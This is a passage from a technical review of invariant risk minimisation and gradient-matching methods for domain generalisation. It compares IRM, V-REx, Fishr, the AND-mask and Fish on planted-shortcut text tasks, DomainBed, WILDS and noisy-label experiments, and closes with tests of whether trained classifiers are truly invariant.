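| Label-generated, IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
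| Confounding, Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding, AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding, IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection bias, Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection bias, AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection bias, IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine configurations when the shortcut was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. When the shortcut was intact, IRM was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected of a model that gives up a useful predictor. IRM's own accuracy fell in eight of the nine configurations when the shortcut was reversed, by up to 19.5 points, so it probably still relied on the shortcut to some extent, although the two sets of data also differ in other ways. Under confounding, for example, the hidden variable changed labels in the training data but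 not in the reversed test data.

IRM works on the plot descriptions even though the genre causes the text rather than the reverse. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that this depends on keeping the class proportions equal across environments. If thrillers were more common in one environment, the best prediction from the same words would differ between environments, and the IRM constraint would penalise a classifier that used only genuine content.

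### The penalty weight, the gap and label noise

Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by accuracy on reversed data, as earlier work on Colored MNIST had done. They tried weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125 in 48 combinations of dataset, mechanism, label noise and shortcut strength, and 100 was best or nearly best in 31. Most differences were small, but on AG News with selection bias and 20% label noise, raising the weight from 100 to 125 cut accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%.

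This search casts doubt on the results for confounding. ERM was more accurate than IRM under confounding on every dataset, at every noise level and with every penalty weight. On AG News with 20% label noise, ERM reached 81.4% and IRM 77.0%, whereas in the main experiment ERM reached 24.4% and IRM 69.9%. The paper says that IRM consistently outperformed ERM in this search, but its figures contradict this, and it doesn't explain why the two experiments differ. The evidence for the other two mechanisms is more consistent.

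Grunenwald and colleagues tested how different the environments have to be by varying the gap between the two environments while holding the shortcut's average strength at 85%, for both the label-generated and selection mechanisms. A small gap was often enough for IRM to improve on ERM, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. This agrees with the earlier calculation on Colored MNIST, in which a narrower gap required a larger penalty weight.

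Label noise hurt ERM far more than IRM. These are accuracies on reversed data with label-generated shortcuts, averaged over several shortcut strengths, with a penalty weight of 100 for IRM:

| Dataset | ERM, no label noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, no label noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| AG News | 80.7 | 30.9 | 73.3 | 80.5 |
| IMDB | 51.6 | 7.5 | 68.5 | 73.8 |

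ERM relies more on the shortcut as the genuine content becomes less reliable. Surprisingly, IRM did better with noisy labels than with clean ones on two of the datasets, and on AG News with clean labels it did worse than ERM. Similarly, Bae and colleagues found that label noise brought IRMv1 closer to a model trained without the shortcut on PunctuatedSST-2, a set of film-review sentences with a planted punctuation shortcut. With 25% label noise, IRMv1 reached 62.0% on reversed data and the model trained without the shortcut reached 62.3%. Without label noise, IRMv1 reached 67.4% and the other model 76.7%.

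Two of the failures described earlier could explain this. In the two-bit problem, IRMv1 accepts a classifier that uses the spurious feature, but only when the core feature is reliable enough. Clean labels also allow large margins, which make the penalty's gradient vanish. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations, but both suggest that label noise makes Colored MNIST easier for IRMv1 than it looks.

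### Gender and actors' names

Because the inserted words had no connection with the tasks, Grunenwald and colleagues also tested shortcuts that carry meaning of their own. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies with each person's profession and gender, to train a classifier to distinguish a profession held mostly by men from one held mostly by women. The classifier did not receive gender as an input, but names and pronouns reveal it. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none of the test biographies.

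Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on reversed data was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, such as physician and nurse (from 28.3% to 72.3% on average), than for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse (from 58.4% to 85.3%). ERM presumably relies less on gender when the professions are easy to tell apart. Results varied considerably between pairs. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is below chance but far above ERM's 8.4%. For DJs and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2.

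Gender and profession are naturally associated in this dataset, but Grunenwald and colleagues created the environments by resampling the biographies according to gender. They also flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender competitive with the other content as a predictor, and raised the penalty weight to 1,000. The experiment shows that IRM can suppress a cue spread over many words when the cue's strength has been deliberately varied across environments.

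ActorCorr, their other dataset, comes closer to testing functional invariance because it compares versions of the same film review. Where a review mentions an actor, a program can replace the name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. In training, 5% of reviews received a replacement. Freeman went with positive reviews and Sandler with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Accuracies at test, in per cent, were:

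| Version of the review | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Actor matches the sentiment | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Actor contradicts the sentiment | 57.4 | 67.1 |

IRM's accuracy varied much less with the actor than ERM's, but it was lower on the original reviews and on the three versions together, where IRM scored 70.4% and ERM 73.9%. With a penalty weight of 10, IRM's overall accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's, at 74.5%, but the contradicting actor still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ERM. When 25% of the training reviews received a replacement, IRM with a weight of 50 had higher overall accuracy than ERM and lost less accuracy to the contradicting actor.

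At a weight of 100, putting Freeman into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler into positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points. The average is a loss of only 4.9 points, but the classifier responds to both names, and its response to Sandler is the opposite of the association in the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may already associate the two names with sentiment to different degrees. The penalty may also contribute, since it uses one average per environment, so errors on positive and negative reviews can cancel.

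### As many shortcuts as environments

These experiments all plant one shortcut and vary it between two environments. Bae and colleagues added a second shortcut to Colored MNIST, a small patch whose position depends on the label. In one training environment, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and the patch 80%. In the other, these rates were swapped. When both correlations were reversed at test time, IRMv1 was 13.4% accurate and V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, was 13.5% accurate.

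The symmetry of the environments explains the failure. When colour and patch suggest the same label, they are right 97% of the time in both environments. When they conflict, the pooled data favour neither, so the best pooled classifier follows shape. This classifier satisfies the full IRM constraint exactly and has the same loss in both environments, so the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both zero at the ERM solution. If both shortcuts agree with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, this classifier's accuracy is 94.5%, 88.0% or 14.5%. IRMv1's measured accuracies were 93.5%, 86.4% and 13.4%, so it had learned essentially this rule. The theorem for linear models requires at least three environments for two spurious features, and this experiment had two environments.

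The alternative that Bae and colleagues propose, meta-IRM, takes a trial training step on one environment and then measures the loss in another. It adjusts the weights from before the step so that these losses become low and similar. For a step of size $\alpha$ on environment $i$,

$$R^j(\theta-\alpha\nabla R^i(\theta))\approx R^j(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla R^i(\theta)\cdot\nabla R^j(\theta),$$

so the method rewards weights at which the two environments' gradients point in similar directions. On the original Colored MNIST it reached 70.4% at test. With ten digit classes and ten colours it reached 73.4%, compared with 58.6% for IRMv1 and 39.2% for ERM. With both colour and patch it reached 54.5%, which looks like a large improvement over IRMv1. But it was only 58.1% accurate when both shortcuts agreed with the label 90% of the time, so it had learned little from shape either. Nor can its advantage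 come from solving the IRM problem more faithfully, because the classifier that uses both shortcuts is the exact solution to that problem here.

### Linear problems that IRMv1 fails

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, looked for the simplest problems on which invariance methods fail. Three of them had also co-written the original IRM paper. Each problem has five core features, five spurious features and three environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time, they shuffle the spurious features across examples, which removes any link to the label. They compare each method with an oracle trained on data whose spurious features are also shuffled.

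In a regression problem like the one in the original IRM paper, IRMv1 came close to the oracle. Its squared errors in the three environments were 0.20, 11.98 and 21.27, compared with 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93 for the oracle and 1.62, 14.25 and 24.22 for ERM.

A numerical version of the cow and camel problem gave a very different result. The background agrees with the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time across the three environments. The animal's features completely determine the label, but they are scaled down by a factor of 100, so a classifier needs large weights to use them. The oracle made almost no errors. IRMv1 was wrong 43%, 50% and 42% of the time, the same error rates as a classifier that uses only the shuffled background. ERM did slightly better, and adding environments did not change this.

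In the remaining problem, the core features separate the classes by a small margin that is the same in every environment, while the spurious features separate them by a larger margin in a direction that changes with the environment. IRMv1 was wrong about half the time with three environments, but approached the oracle's error rate with about six, one more than the number of spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived the same threshold for a similar model.

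Aubin and colleagues also ran each problem with the features mixed by a random rotation, which made little difference to IRMv1's results. They chose all settings on held-out data where the shortcut still predicted the label. This is fairer than tuning on the test environment, but it favours weak penalties because a classifier that uses the shortcut scores better on such data. Some of the failures may come from the choice of settings rather than the objective.

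### From a linear layer to a whole network

A frozen encoder avoids one of the main weaknesses of IRMv1, whose penalty almost disappears once a network fits every training example. Grunenwald and colleagues trained 768 weights per class, and each training environment contained tens of thousands of texts, many with flipped labels. The linear layer therefore could not memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, whereas a fully trained network can. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that IRM methods performed much worse with slightly larger networks or less data.

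Bae and colleagues found that halving the Colored MNIST training set to 12,500 images per environment lowered IRMv1's test accuracy from 66.9% to 58.5%, even though the penalty was close to zero. Meta-IRM's accuracy fell only from 70.4% to 68.3%. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully trained language models to future work.

Planting shortcuts also guarantees that the spurious feature varies between environments while the core feature does not, which users of IRM must otherwise assume. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov that compared constructed and existing environments on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. IRM did better when the environments were built to differ in how common a known bias was, and brought little benefit when they were the genres already present in the data.

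## Benchmarks with natural shifts and the gradient-matching methods tried on them

Natural environments, such as hospitals or camera locations, differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows in advance which features are spurious. Researchers have tested IRM on such data using two benchmarks, DomainBed and WILDS. They have also used these benchmarks to test related methods that train a network to have more equal losses across environments, or more similar gradients with respect to its weights.

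### Matching losses and gradient variances

V-REx (Krueger and colleagues) is the simplest of these methods and penalises differences in loss between environments. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) gives the penalty for two environments, A and B, as $(R^A-R^B)^2$. A classifier with zero penalty has risk invariance across the training environments, but not necessarily across others.

Equal losses and environment invariance can each hold without the other. V-REx solves the two-bit problem, in which IRMv1 still uses colour. The losses in the two environments differ there by a multiple of $w_2(0.8w_1-1)$, so they are equal only if $w_2=0$ or $w_1=1.25$. With $w_1=1.25$ the loss is at least 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the shape rule, so V-REx selects the shape rule. But in the regression example from the original IRM paper, V-REx penalises the correct predictor even though it is invariant,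 because the noise differs between environments and the squared error is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, compares the spread of gradients. Each training example has its own gradient with respect to the weights. Let $v_e$ be the list of variances of these gradients in environment $e$, one for each weight, and $\bar v$ the average of these lists over the $E$ environments. The penalty is

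$$\frac1E\sum_e\|v_e-\bar v\|^2 .$$

For the bias of the last layer, an example's gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, and its square is the squared error. Fishr therefore contains a version of V-REx. Fishr matches gradient variances, which also approximate the curvature of the loss, so it pushes the environments towards similar loss surfaces. On Colored MNIST, the squared difference between the two training losses was 0.01 after ERM and about 0.000004 after Fishr. Because Fishr pushes the training losses to be equal, label noise that differs between environments would cause much the same problem for it as for V-REx.

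### Agreement on the direction of an update

The AND-mask leaves the objective alone and changes the update. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, compute each environment's gradient separately and update weight $\theta_j$ only if

$$\Big|\sum_{e=1}^{E}\operatorname{sign}\frac{\partial R^e}{\partial\theta_j}\Big|\ \ge\ \tau E .$$

With $\tau=1$, the mask allows an update to a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in every environment. If the signs are random, this happens with probability 1/512 for ten environments, so the mask blocks nearly all such updates. With three environments, the probability is 1/4.

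To test the AND-mask, Parascandolo and colleagues built a task in which the core feature forms interlocking spirals, which are hard to separate, and each environment has its own easy linear shortcut. Of the methods they compared, which included IRM, only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. They also treated each CIFAR10 image as a separate environment and found that the mask stopped a network from memorising random labels.

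Colored MNIST shows why requiring gradients to agree in sign can be too weak a condition. Colour predicts the label in both training environments, so both gradients increase the weight on colour from zero. For a classifier that adds a shape logit and a colour logit, the gradients take opposite signs only once the colour logit passes about 1.39, the best value for the environment where colour is right 80% of the time. This is larger than the shape logit of 1.10, so the predicted class still follows colour. The mask blocks features whose correlation with the label changes sign between environments, but not features whose correlation changes only in strength.

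Fish rewards environments whose gradients point the same way. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, start from the objective

$$\frac1E\sum_e R^e-\gamma\,\frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{i<j}\nabla R^i\cdot\nabla R^j .$$

Minimising this directly requires second derivatives. Fish avoids them by copying the weights $\theta$ to $\tilde\theta$, moving the copy one gradient step on a batch from each environment in random order, and then moving the original part of the way towards the copy:

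$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta).$$

As in meta-IRM, the method takes a step on one environment before computing the gradient on the next. With two environments and steps of size $\alpha$, averaging over both orders adds approximately $-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla(\nabla R^i\cdot\nabla R^j)$ to the sum of the two gradients. Gradient descent subtracts this term, which pushes up the inner product of the two gradients.

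Neither the AND-mask nor Fish imposes a condition that would make the finished classifier invariant. If a network fits every environment perfectly, all the gradients are zero, whichever features it uses. Koyama and Yamaguchi's method minimises differences between the environments' average gradients, and Shi and colleagues object that these differences vanish at any common optimum. They argue that Fish avoids this problem because its objective can favour a solution that falls short of the optimum but still has aligned gradients.

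The Fish paper gives an example with one core input and three spurious ones, two of which are active in training. ERM was 97% accurate in training and 57% at test, while Fish was 93% accurate on both, the same as a rule that uses only the core input. Yet Fish gave the core input a weight of 0.4 and each of the two active spurious inputs a weight of 0.2. Its score still changes with the spurious inputs, so the classifier is not functionally invariant.

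### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for training across environments, but they had tested them with different datasets, networks and tuning rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing the methods under the same conditions. It contains Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST with digits rotated by six different angles, and five other image datasets. For example, PACS consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. For each environment in a dataset, the network trains on the other environments and is tested on that one.

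Every method gets 20 random choices of settings per test environment, and the procedure is repeated three times. The original study trained 45,900 networks. With a modern pretrained network and standard image augmentation, ERM beat the best earlier published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS, it scored 85.7%, while the best earlier result was 84.5%.

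Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compare three such rules. One uses held-out data from the training environments, which assumes that the test data will be similar. Another leaves out each training environment in turn, which assumes that the training and test environments come from a common population. The third, which they call an oracle, uses data from the test environment. They do not consider it a valid benchmark, though they limit it to 20 queries and do not use it to decide when to stop training.

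The table shows how much the rule matters. The first two columns of figures give accuracy on the Colored MNIST environment with reversed colour. The last column averages the scores that Ramé and colleagues report for the five image datasets, using the oracle to choose the settings. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reversed colour, oracle | Reversed colour, training environments choose | Five picture collections, oracle |
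|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.7 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| IRM | 58.5 | 10.2 | 60.6 |
| V-REx | 55.2 | 10.2 | 62.5 |
| AND-mask | 30.2 | 10.0 | 63.3 |
| Fish | – | – | 64.8 |
| Fishr | 58.9 | 10.1 | 65.7 |

When models are selected using validation data from the training environments, every method with a figure in the table falls to the accuracy of a classifier that uses only colour. As in the linear problems of Aubin and colleagues, this selection method favours weak penalties, because the shortcut still works on the validation data. IRM's random search produced networks that were nearly 60% accurate with reversed colour, but they were not selected. Holding out each training environment in turn for validation would not help, because colour predicts the label in both.

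Oracle selection also accounts for much of Fishr's lead over ERM. Fishr averages 70.8% over all seven datasets and ERM 68.7%, but Colored MNIST accounts for 1.6 of those 2.1 points. When models are selected on the training environments instead, the averages are 67.1% and 66.6%. With this second selection rule, Shi and colleagues report 67.1% for Fish, 67.0% for ERM and 66.0% for IRM on an earlier set of runs. Differences this small would hardly justify a more complicated method, though Fishr's advantage on the five picture collections is fairly consistent. With oracle selection, it beat ERM on all five, by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

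SAND-mask, a refinement of the AND-mask, did no better. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi and colleagues (2021) found that a network can get stuck where the original mask blocks most updates, so their version weights each update by how closely the environments agree on its size as well as its direction. With the oracle, SAND-mask averaged 67.2% over the seven datasets, against 67.5% for the AND-mask.

### WILDS and the case of Camelyon17

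WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, takes its environments from practical uses of machine learning. Shi and colleagues compared Fish with the published scores for ERM and IRM on six WILDS datasets. Higher scores are better, and all are percentages except those for PovertyMap, which are correlations.

| Dataset and environments | Measure | ERM | IRM | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap, 23 countries | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
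| Camelyon17, 5 hospitals | Accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 | 74.7 |
| FMoW, 16 years and 5 regions | Worst-group accuracy | 32.8 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| CivilComments, 8 demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 66.3 | 72.8 |
| iWildCam, 324 camera locations | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 22.0 |
| Amazon, 7,676 reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |

IRM's one large gain is on CivilComments, where a classifier labels online comments as toxic or harmless. But standard training with reweighted examples scored 66.2% there, and the benchmark's other methods also used special sampling on this dataset. The sampling could account for all of IRM's gain. Fish did even better without special sampling.

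Fish's score on Camelyon17 has not held up as well. Fish starts from a network that has already had some ordinary training, and Shi and colleagues chose the amount of that training by test accuracy. Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Block Disentanglement*, chose it using data from the training hospitals instead. Fish's accuracy was then 25 points lower, at 49.1%, which is about what guessing would give. ERM scored 65.8% and IRM 66.3%. They chose settings the same way on their version of Colored MNIST, which has ten classes and white digits at test, and IRM scored 37.0% and ERM 37.8%.

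Makino and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their own method, which mixes the hospitals' representations until they are hard to tell apart. As they raised the weight of the mixing term, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.7% at the unseen hospital but fell at the training hospitals. Tuning the weight on validation data from the training hospitals would have set it to zero, so they did not tune it and reported results for several values.

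Scores on Camelyon17 are also hard to compare between papers. ERM reached 81.6% in the SITAR experiments, which used a different set-up. Differences in training and evaluation can evidently matter more than the choice between these methods.

### Label noise

A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are flipped. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, asked whether IRM's advantage on this dataset comes from handling noisy labels better, and whether it also holds on natural data.

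They explain why noise drives ERM towards shortcuts by counting the examples that a classifier has to memorise. Suppose that the core feature determines the true label, that a spurious feature agrees with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ training examples, and that noise flips a share $\eta$ of the labels. A classifier that uses the core feature must memorise the $\eta n$ flipped examples. One that uses the spurious feature must memorise every example where that feature disagrees with the noisy label, which comes to

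$$\eta n+n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

The second term is the number of extra examples the model must memorise if it relies on the shortcut. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 10 when the labels are clean and 5 when a quarter are wrong. The core feature usually needs larger weights, which makes it less likely to be learned because gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. Qiao and Low prove that, in an overparameterised linear model, the spurious solution has the smaller weights once using the shortcut feature reduces them by more than the extra memorisation increases them. That increase shrinks with label noise and grows with the amount of data.

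IRMv1 resists memorisation, and its gradient shows how. Take one example with a positive label and logit $\phi$, and treat it as an environment of its own. With $\sigma$ the predicted probability, the penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$1+2\lambda\,\phi\,(1-\sigma)(\phi\sigma-1).$$

For a large penalty weight $\lambda$, this factor is negative for logits between nearly zero and about 1.28, so training pushes them back down instead of up, which hinders memorisation. Qiao and Low conclude that the penalty prevents overconfident predictions in general, but above 1.28 the factor is greater than 1, so the penalty pushes the logit further up.

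The barrier matters in practice. When networks were trained on Colored MNIST for four times as long as usual, ERM memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not. A network that had memorised everything would have had almost no penalty, because its gradient would have vanished, but the IRM and V-REx networks did not reach that point. Without label noise, ERM did about as well as the other methods on this dataset, and the other methods' advantage over ERM grew as the noise increased.

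On photographs, the advantage disappeared. Qiao and Low fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In Waterbirds and CelebA they used the four combinations of label and shortcut as environments. In Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, they made two environments in which the shortcut differed slightly in strength, which is closer to what IRM assumes. They chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

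| Dataset | ERM, clean | IRM, clean | V-REx, clean | ERM, 10% noise | IRM, 10% noise | V-REx, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 64.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 | 75.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| CelebA | 88.1 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 63.1 | 59.3 | 60.2 |

With noisy labels, IRM did worse than ERM on all four datasets, the opposite of what Colored MNIST would suggest. V-REx did better than ERM in the two versions with mixed environments and worse in the others. On the DomainBed image datasets, noise hurt all the methods about equally, and IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM.

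Qiao and Low suggest that a pretrained network needs so few training steps that it hardly memorises wrong labels. A shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the core feature. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair, whereas in Colored MNIST colour is much easier to recognise than shape.

### Gradient matching in a language model

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, by Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), applies a softer version of the AND-mask to language models. The aim is for a small model trained on a larger one's worked solutions to learn the reasoning instead of the vocabulary of one subject. To create the environments, GPT-4.5 reduces a problem to its logical structure and rewrites it as a problem in mathematics, medicine, law and science, so that the wording varies while the logic stays the same.

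The student is LLaMA-2-7B with low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. For each entry $j$ of a weight matrix, Cheng and colleagues compute the average gradient $\bar g_j$ over the four versions and the variance $V_j$ between them. The update uses

$$\bar g_j\,e^{-\tau V_j},\qquad \tau=0.5,$$

which shrinks the entries on which the versions disagree. A final step compresses the result back into the form of the adapters.

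The table gives accuracy in per cent on the out-of-distribution parts of three reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| SAND-mask | 71.4 | 66.8 | 74.3 |
| Four versions, no mask | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Four versions with mask | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

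The score on ARB is 14.3 points higher than with standard fine-tuning, but 10 of those points come from training on the four versions and averaging their gradients in the ordinary way. The mask adds about four points on each benchmark, several times the spread between runs. Replacing it with a binary AND-mask gave 77.3% on ARB, adding about half as much as the original mask.

The figures for IRM and V-REx are not evidence that their penalties help here. If those methods trained on the four versions, they did worse than plain averaging on the same data. If they trained on something else, the comparison with standard fine-tuning mixes the effects of the penalty and the data. The test subjects are also not entirely new, because the rewritten problems include legal and scientific versions, even though the ARB test withholds law and biology from training.

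It is also unclear how the mask can have the effect that Cheng and colleagues report. The mask halves an entry's update when the gradients of the four versions differ in that entry by a standard deviation of about 1.2. But the matrices here are 4,096 by 4,096, so if the whole gradient has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.0002, and the mask multiplies it by almost exactly 1. For the mask to have the reported effect, the gradients would have to be much larger, or the program would have to rescale them first, and the printed algorithm has no such step.

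Cheng and colleagues also measure how much the student's internal representation varies between the four versions of a problem. This variance fell from 0.142 with standard fine-tuning to 0.072 with the four versions and 0.031 with the mask. That would be a more direct sign of invariance than accuracy, but variance depends on the scale of the representation. Dividing every number in the representation by ten would divide the variance by 100 without making the student less sensitive to the subject.

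### Why gains on planted shortcuts do not carry over

Some of the weak results occur because the environments are too similar. In Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, the strength of the shortcut differs by less than two percentage points between the two environments, compared with ten on Colored MNIST. By the earlier calculation, a gap this small requires a much larger penalty weight and much more data. Most of the DomainBed image datasets also have only three training environments, which, according to the linear theory, is enough for at most two spurious features.

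But having more environments did not help in WILDS. IRM trailed ERM most on iWildCam, which has 324 camera locations, and also trailed it on Amazon, which has 7,676 reviewers. Shi and colleagues think these methods fail there because there are so many environments. Having many environments can also make a special method unnecessary. In one of their experiments, each training environment paired two shapes with two colours of its own. Fish passed 90% test accuracy with about 10 environments, while ERM stayed at chance until there were 20. With 40 or more, ERM reached 95% as well, presumably because learning the shapes was by then easier than memorising at least 80 colours.

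Optimisation failures account for other results. On DomainNet, the largest of the image datasets, IRM scored 28.0% with the oracle and ERM 41.3%. IRM with a very small penalty weight is practically ERM, so a thorough search of the settings would not have left it 13 points behind. Fishr's success on Colored MNIST depended on using a running average to smooth its estimates of gradient variance, which are noisy because DomainBed trains on small batches. Without the running average, its oracle accuracy with reversed colour was 34.0% instead of 58.9%. In the original Colored MNIST set-up, with batches of 25,000 images, it reached 69.5% without smoothing.

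Better optimisation would still not help much on data where relying on a shortcut does little harm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably gives little information about how images relate to labels; a sketch of a dog, for example, is still labelled a dog. Makino and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues, who studied 172 datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar environments often rises together. When it does, ERM is hard to beat, because whatever improves accuracy in the training environments also improves it in the test environments. Makino and colleagues confirmed this pattern on PACS and VLCS but found the opposite on Camelyon17, where doing better at a new hospital requires losing accuracy at the training hospitals.

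Some researchers argue that ERM already learns good enough features, especially when it starts from a pretrained network. Consistent with this, Qiao and Low obtained high worst-group accuracies with ERM on clean photographs. But a classifier with good features available may still use the wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the last layer on Colored MNIST, ERM did far worse than IRMv1 with the same features.

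On the picture collections, methods with quite different penalties all end up close to ERM or below it. The most likely reason is that these benchmarks rarely reverse a shortcut that the network depends on, so removing the shortcut gains little. This does not explain the results on Camelyon17, where relying on hospital-specific features does hurt performance. The main obstacle there seems to be choosing the settings without data from the new hospital.

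### What a benchmark score can reveal

A high score on data with a reversed shortcut rules out complete reliance on that shortcut, but it can also reward a classifier for relying on the shortcut the wrong way round. Ramé and colleagues ran three versions of Fishr in the original Colored MNIST set-up, applying the penalty to different parts of the network:

| Weights under the penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, colour reversed | Test accuracy, grey images |
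|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Last layer | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| All but the last layer | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

The last version has the best test score and is the least invariant of the three. Its accuracy falls by about eight points when colour goes from misleading to helpful, which means it has learned to treat colour as evidence for the opposite label. A classifier that ignored colour would be equally accurate in all three columns, apart from small differences due to memorisation and chance. A benchmark that reported only the reversed environment would rank the three in the wrong order.

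A low score is just as ambiguous. When a classifier does worse on sketches than on photographs, it may have relied on backgrounds that the sketches lack, or it may have ignored the background and failed to recognise a drawn outline. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the core feature changes as well as the background.

An improvement over ERM need not come from agreement between environments. Shi and colleagues tested this by running Fish with randomly assigned groups in place of the real environments. On the dataset of shapes and colours, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, so the gain there depended on the environments. On Office-Home, it fell from 68.6% to 66.5%, which was also ERM's accuracy. On VLCS, Fish scored 77.7% with random groups and 77.6% with real environments, while ERM scored 77.5%. The VLCS results give no sign that Fish learned anything from the differences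 between environments.

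## Tests of whether a trained classifier is invariant

With access to a trained classifier, a tester can do more than measure accuracy. They can change the spurious feature and watch the score, compute gradients, or look for the feature in the representation. Each test bears on a different meaning of invariance. (Environment invariance requires a different comparison, of the average label at each score across environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues made on Colored MNIST.)

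### Replacing the feature with other values

The most direct test of functional invariance changes only the spurious feature in held-out inputs and compares the outputs. If 300 randomly chosen images all keep their predicted class, the true share of images that would change class is below 1% with 95% confidence. This result covers only the replacements tested and only the predicted class. A thorough test also compares scores, because a classifier such as the IRMv1 solution to the two-bit problem can respond to colour without changing its predicted class.

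*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) used such tests to compare learned invariance with invariance built into a network. The networks had to ignore rotations of MNIST digits by multiples of 90 degrees, or sideways shifts. Neither rotation nor shift predicts the label, so they are not shortcuts, but the test works the same way for shortcuts. In one network, the first layer applied the same weights to every rotated version of the image and pooled the results, so the output could not depend on the rotation. A second network learned from randomly transformed images. A third also learned from such images, with an added penalty on the squared difference between the logits for an image and its transformed version.

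Moskalev and colleagues used three measures. The logit error is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits. The probability error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The saliency similarity compares maps of the pixels that drive the prediction, after turning both maps to the same orientation, and is 1 if the network uses the same parts of the digit every time.

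| Transformation and training | Accuracy (%) | Logit error | Probability error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shared weights | 94.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rotation, transformed images | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Rotation, transformed images and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| Shift, shared weights | 96.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shift, transformed images | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
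| Shift, transformed images and penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

Training on transformed images gave almost the same accuracy as sharing weights, and the predicted probabilities changed little. But the logit error was 98.6, which corresponds to a typical distance of 14 between the two sets of logits. The probabilities can stay similar despite this difference because they saturate. If the correct class's logit is 10 above the others in one orientation and 20 above them in another, its probability is nearly 100% in both. The low saliency similarity suggests that the network had learned largely separate features for each orientation.

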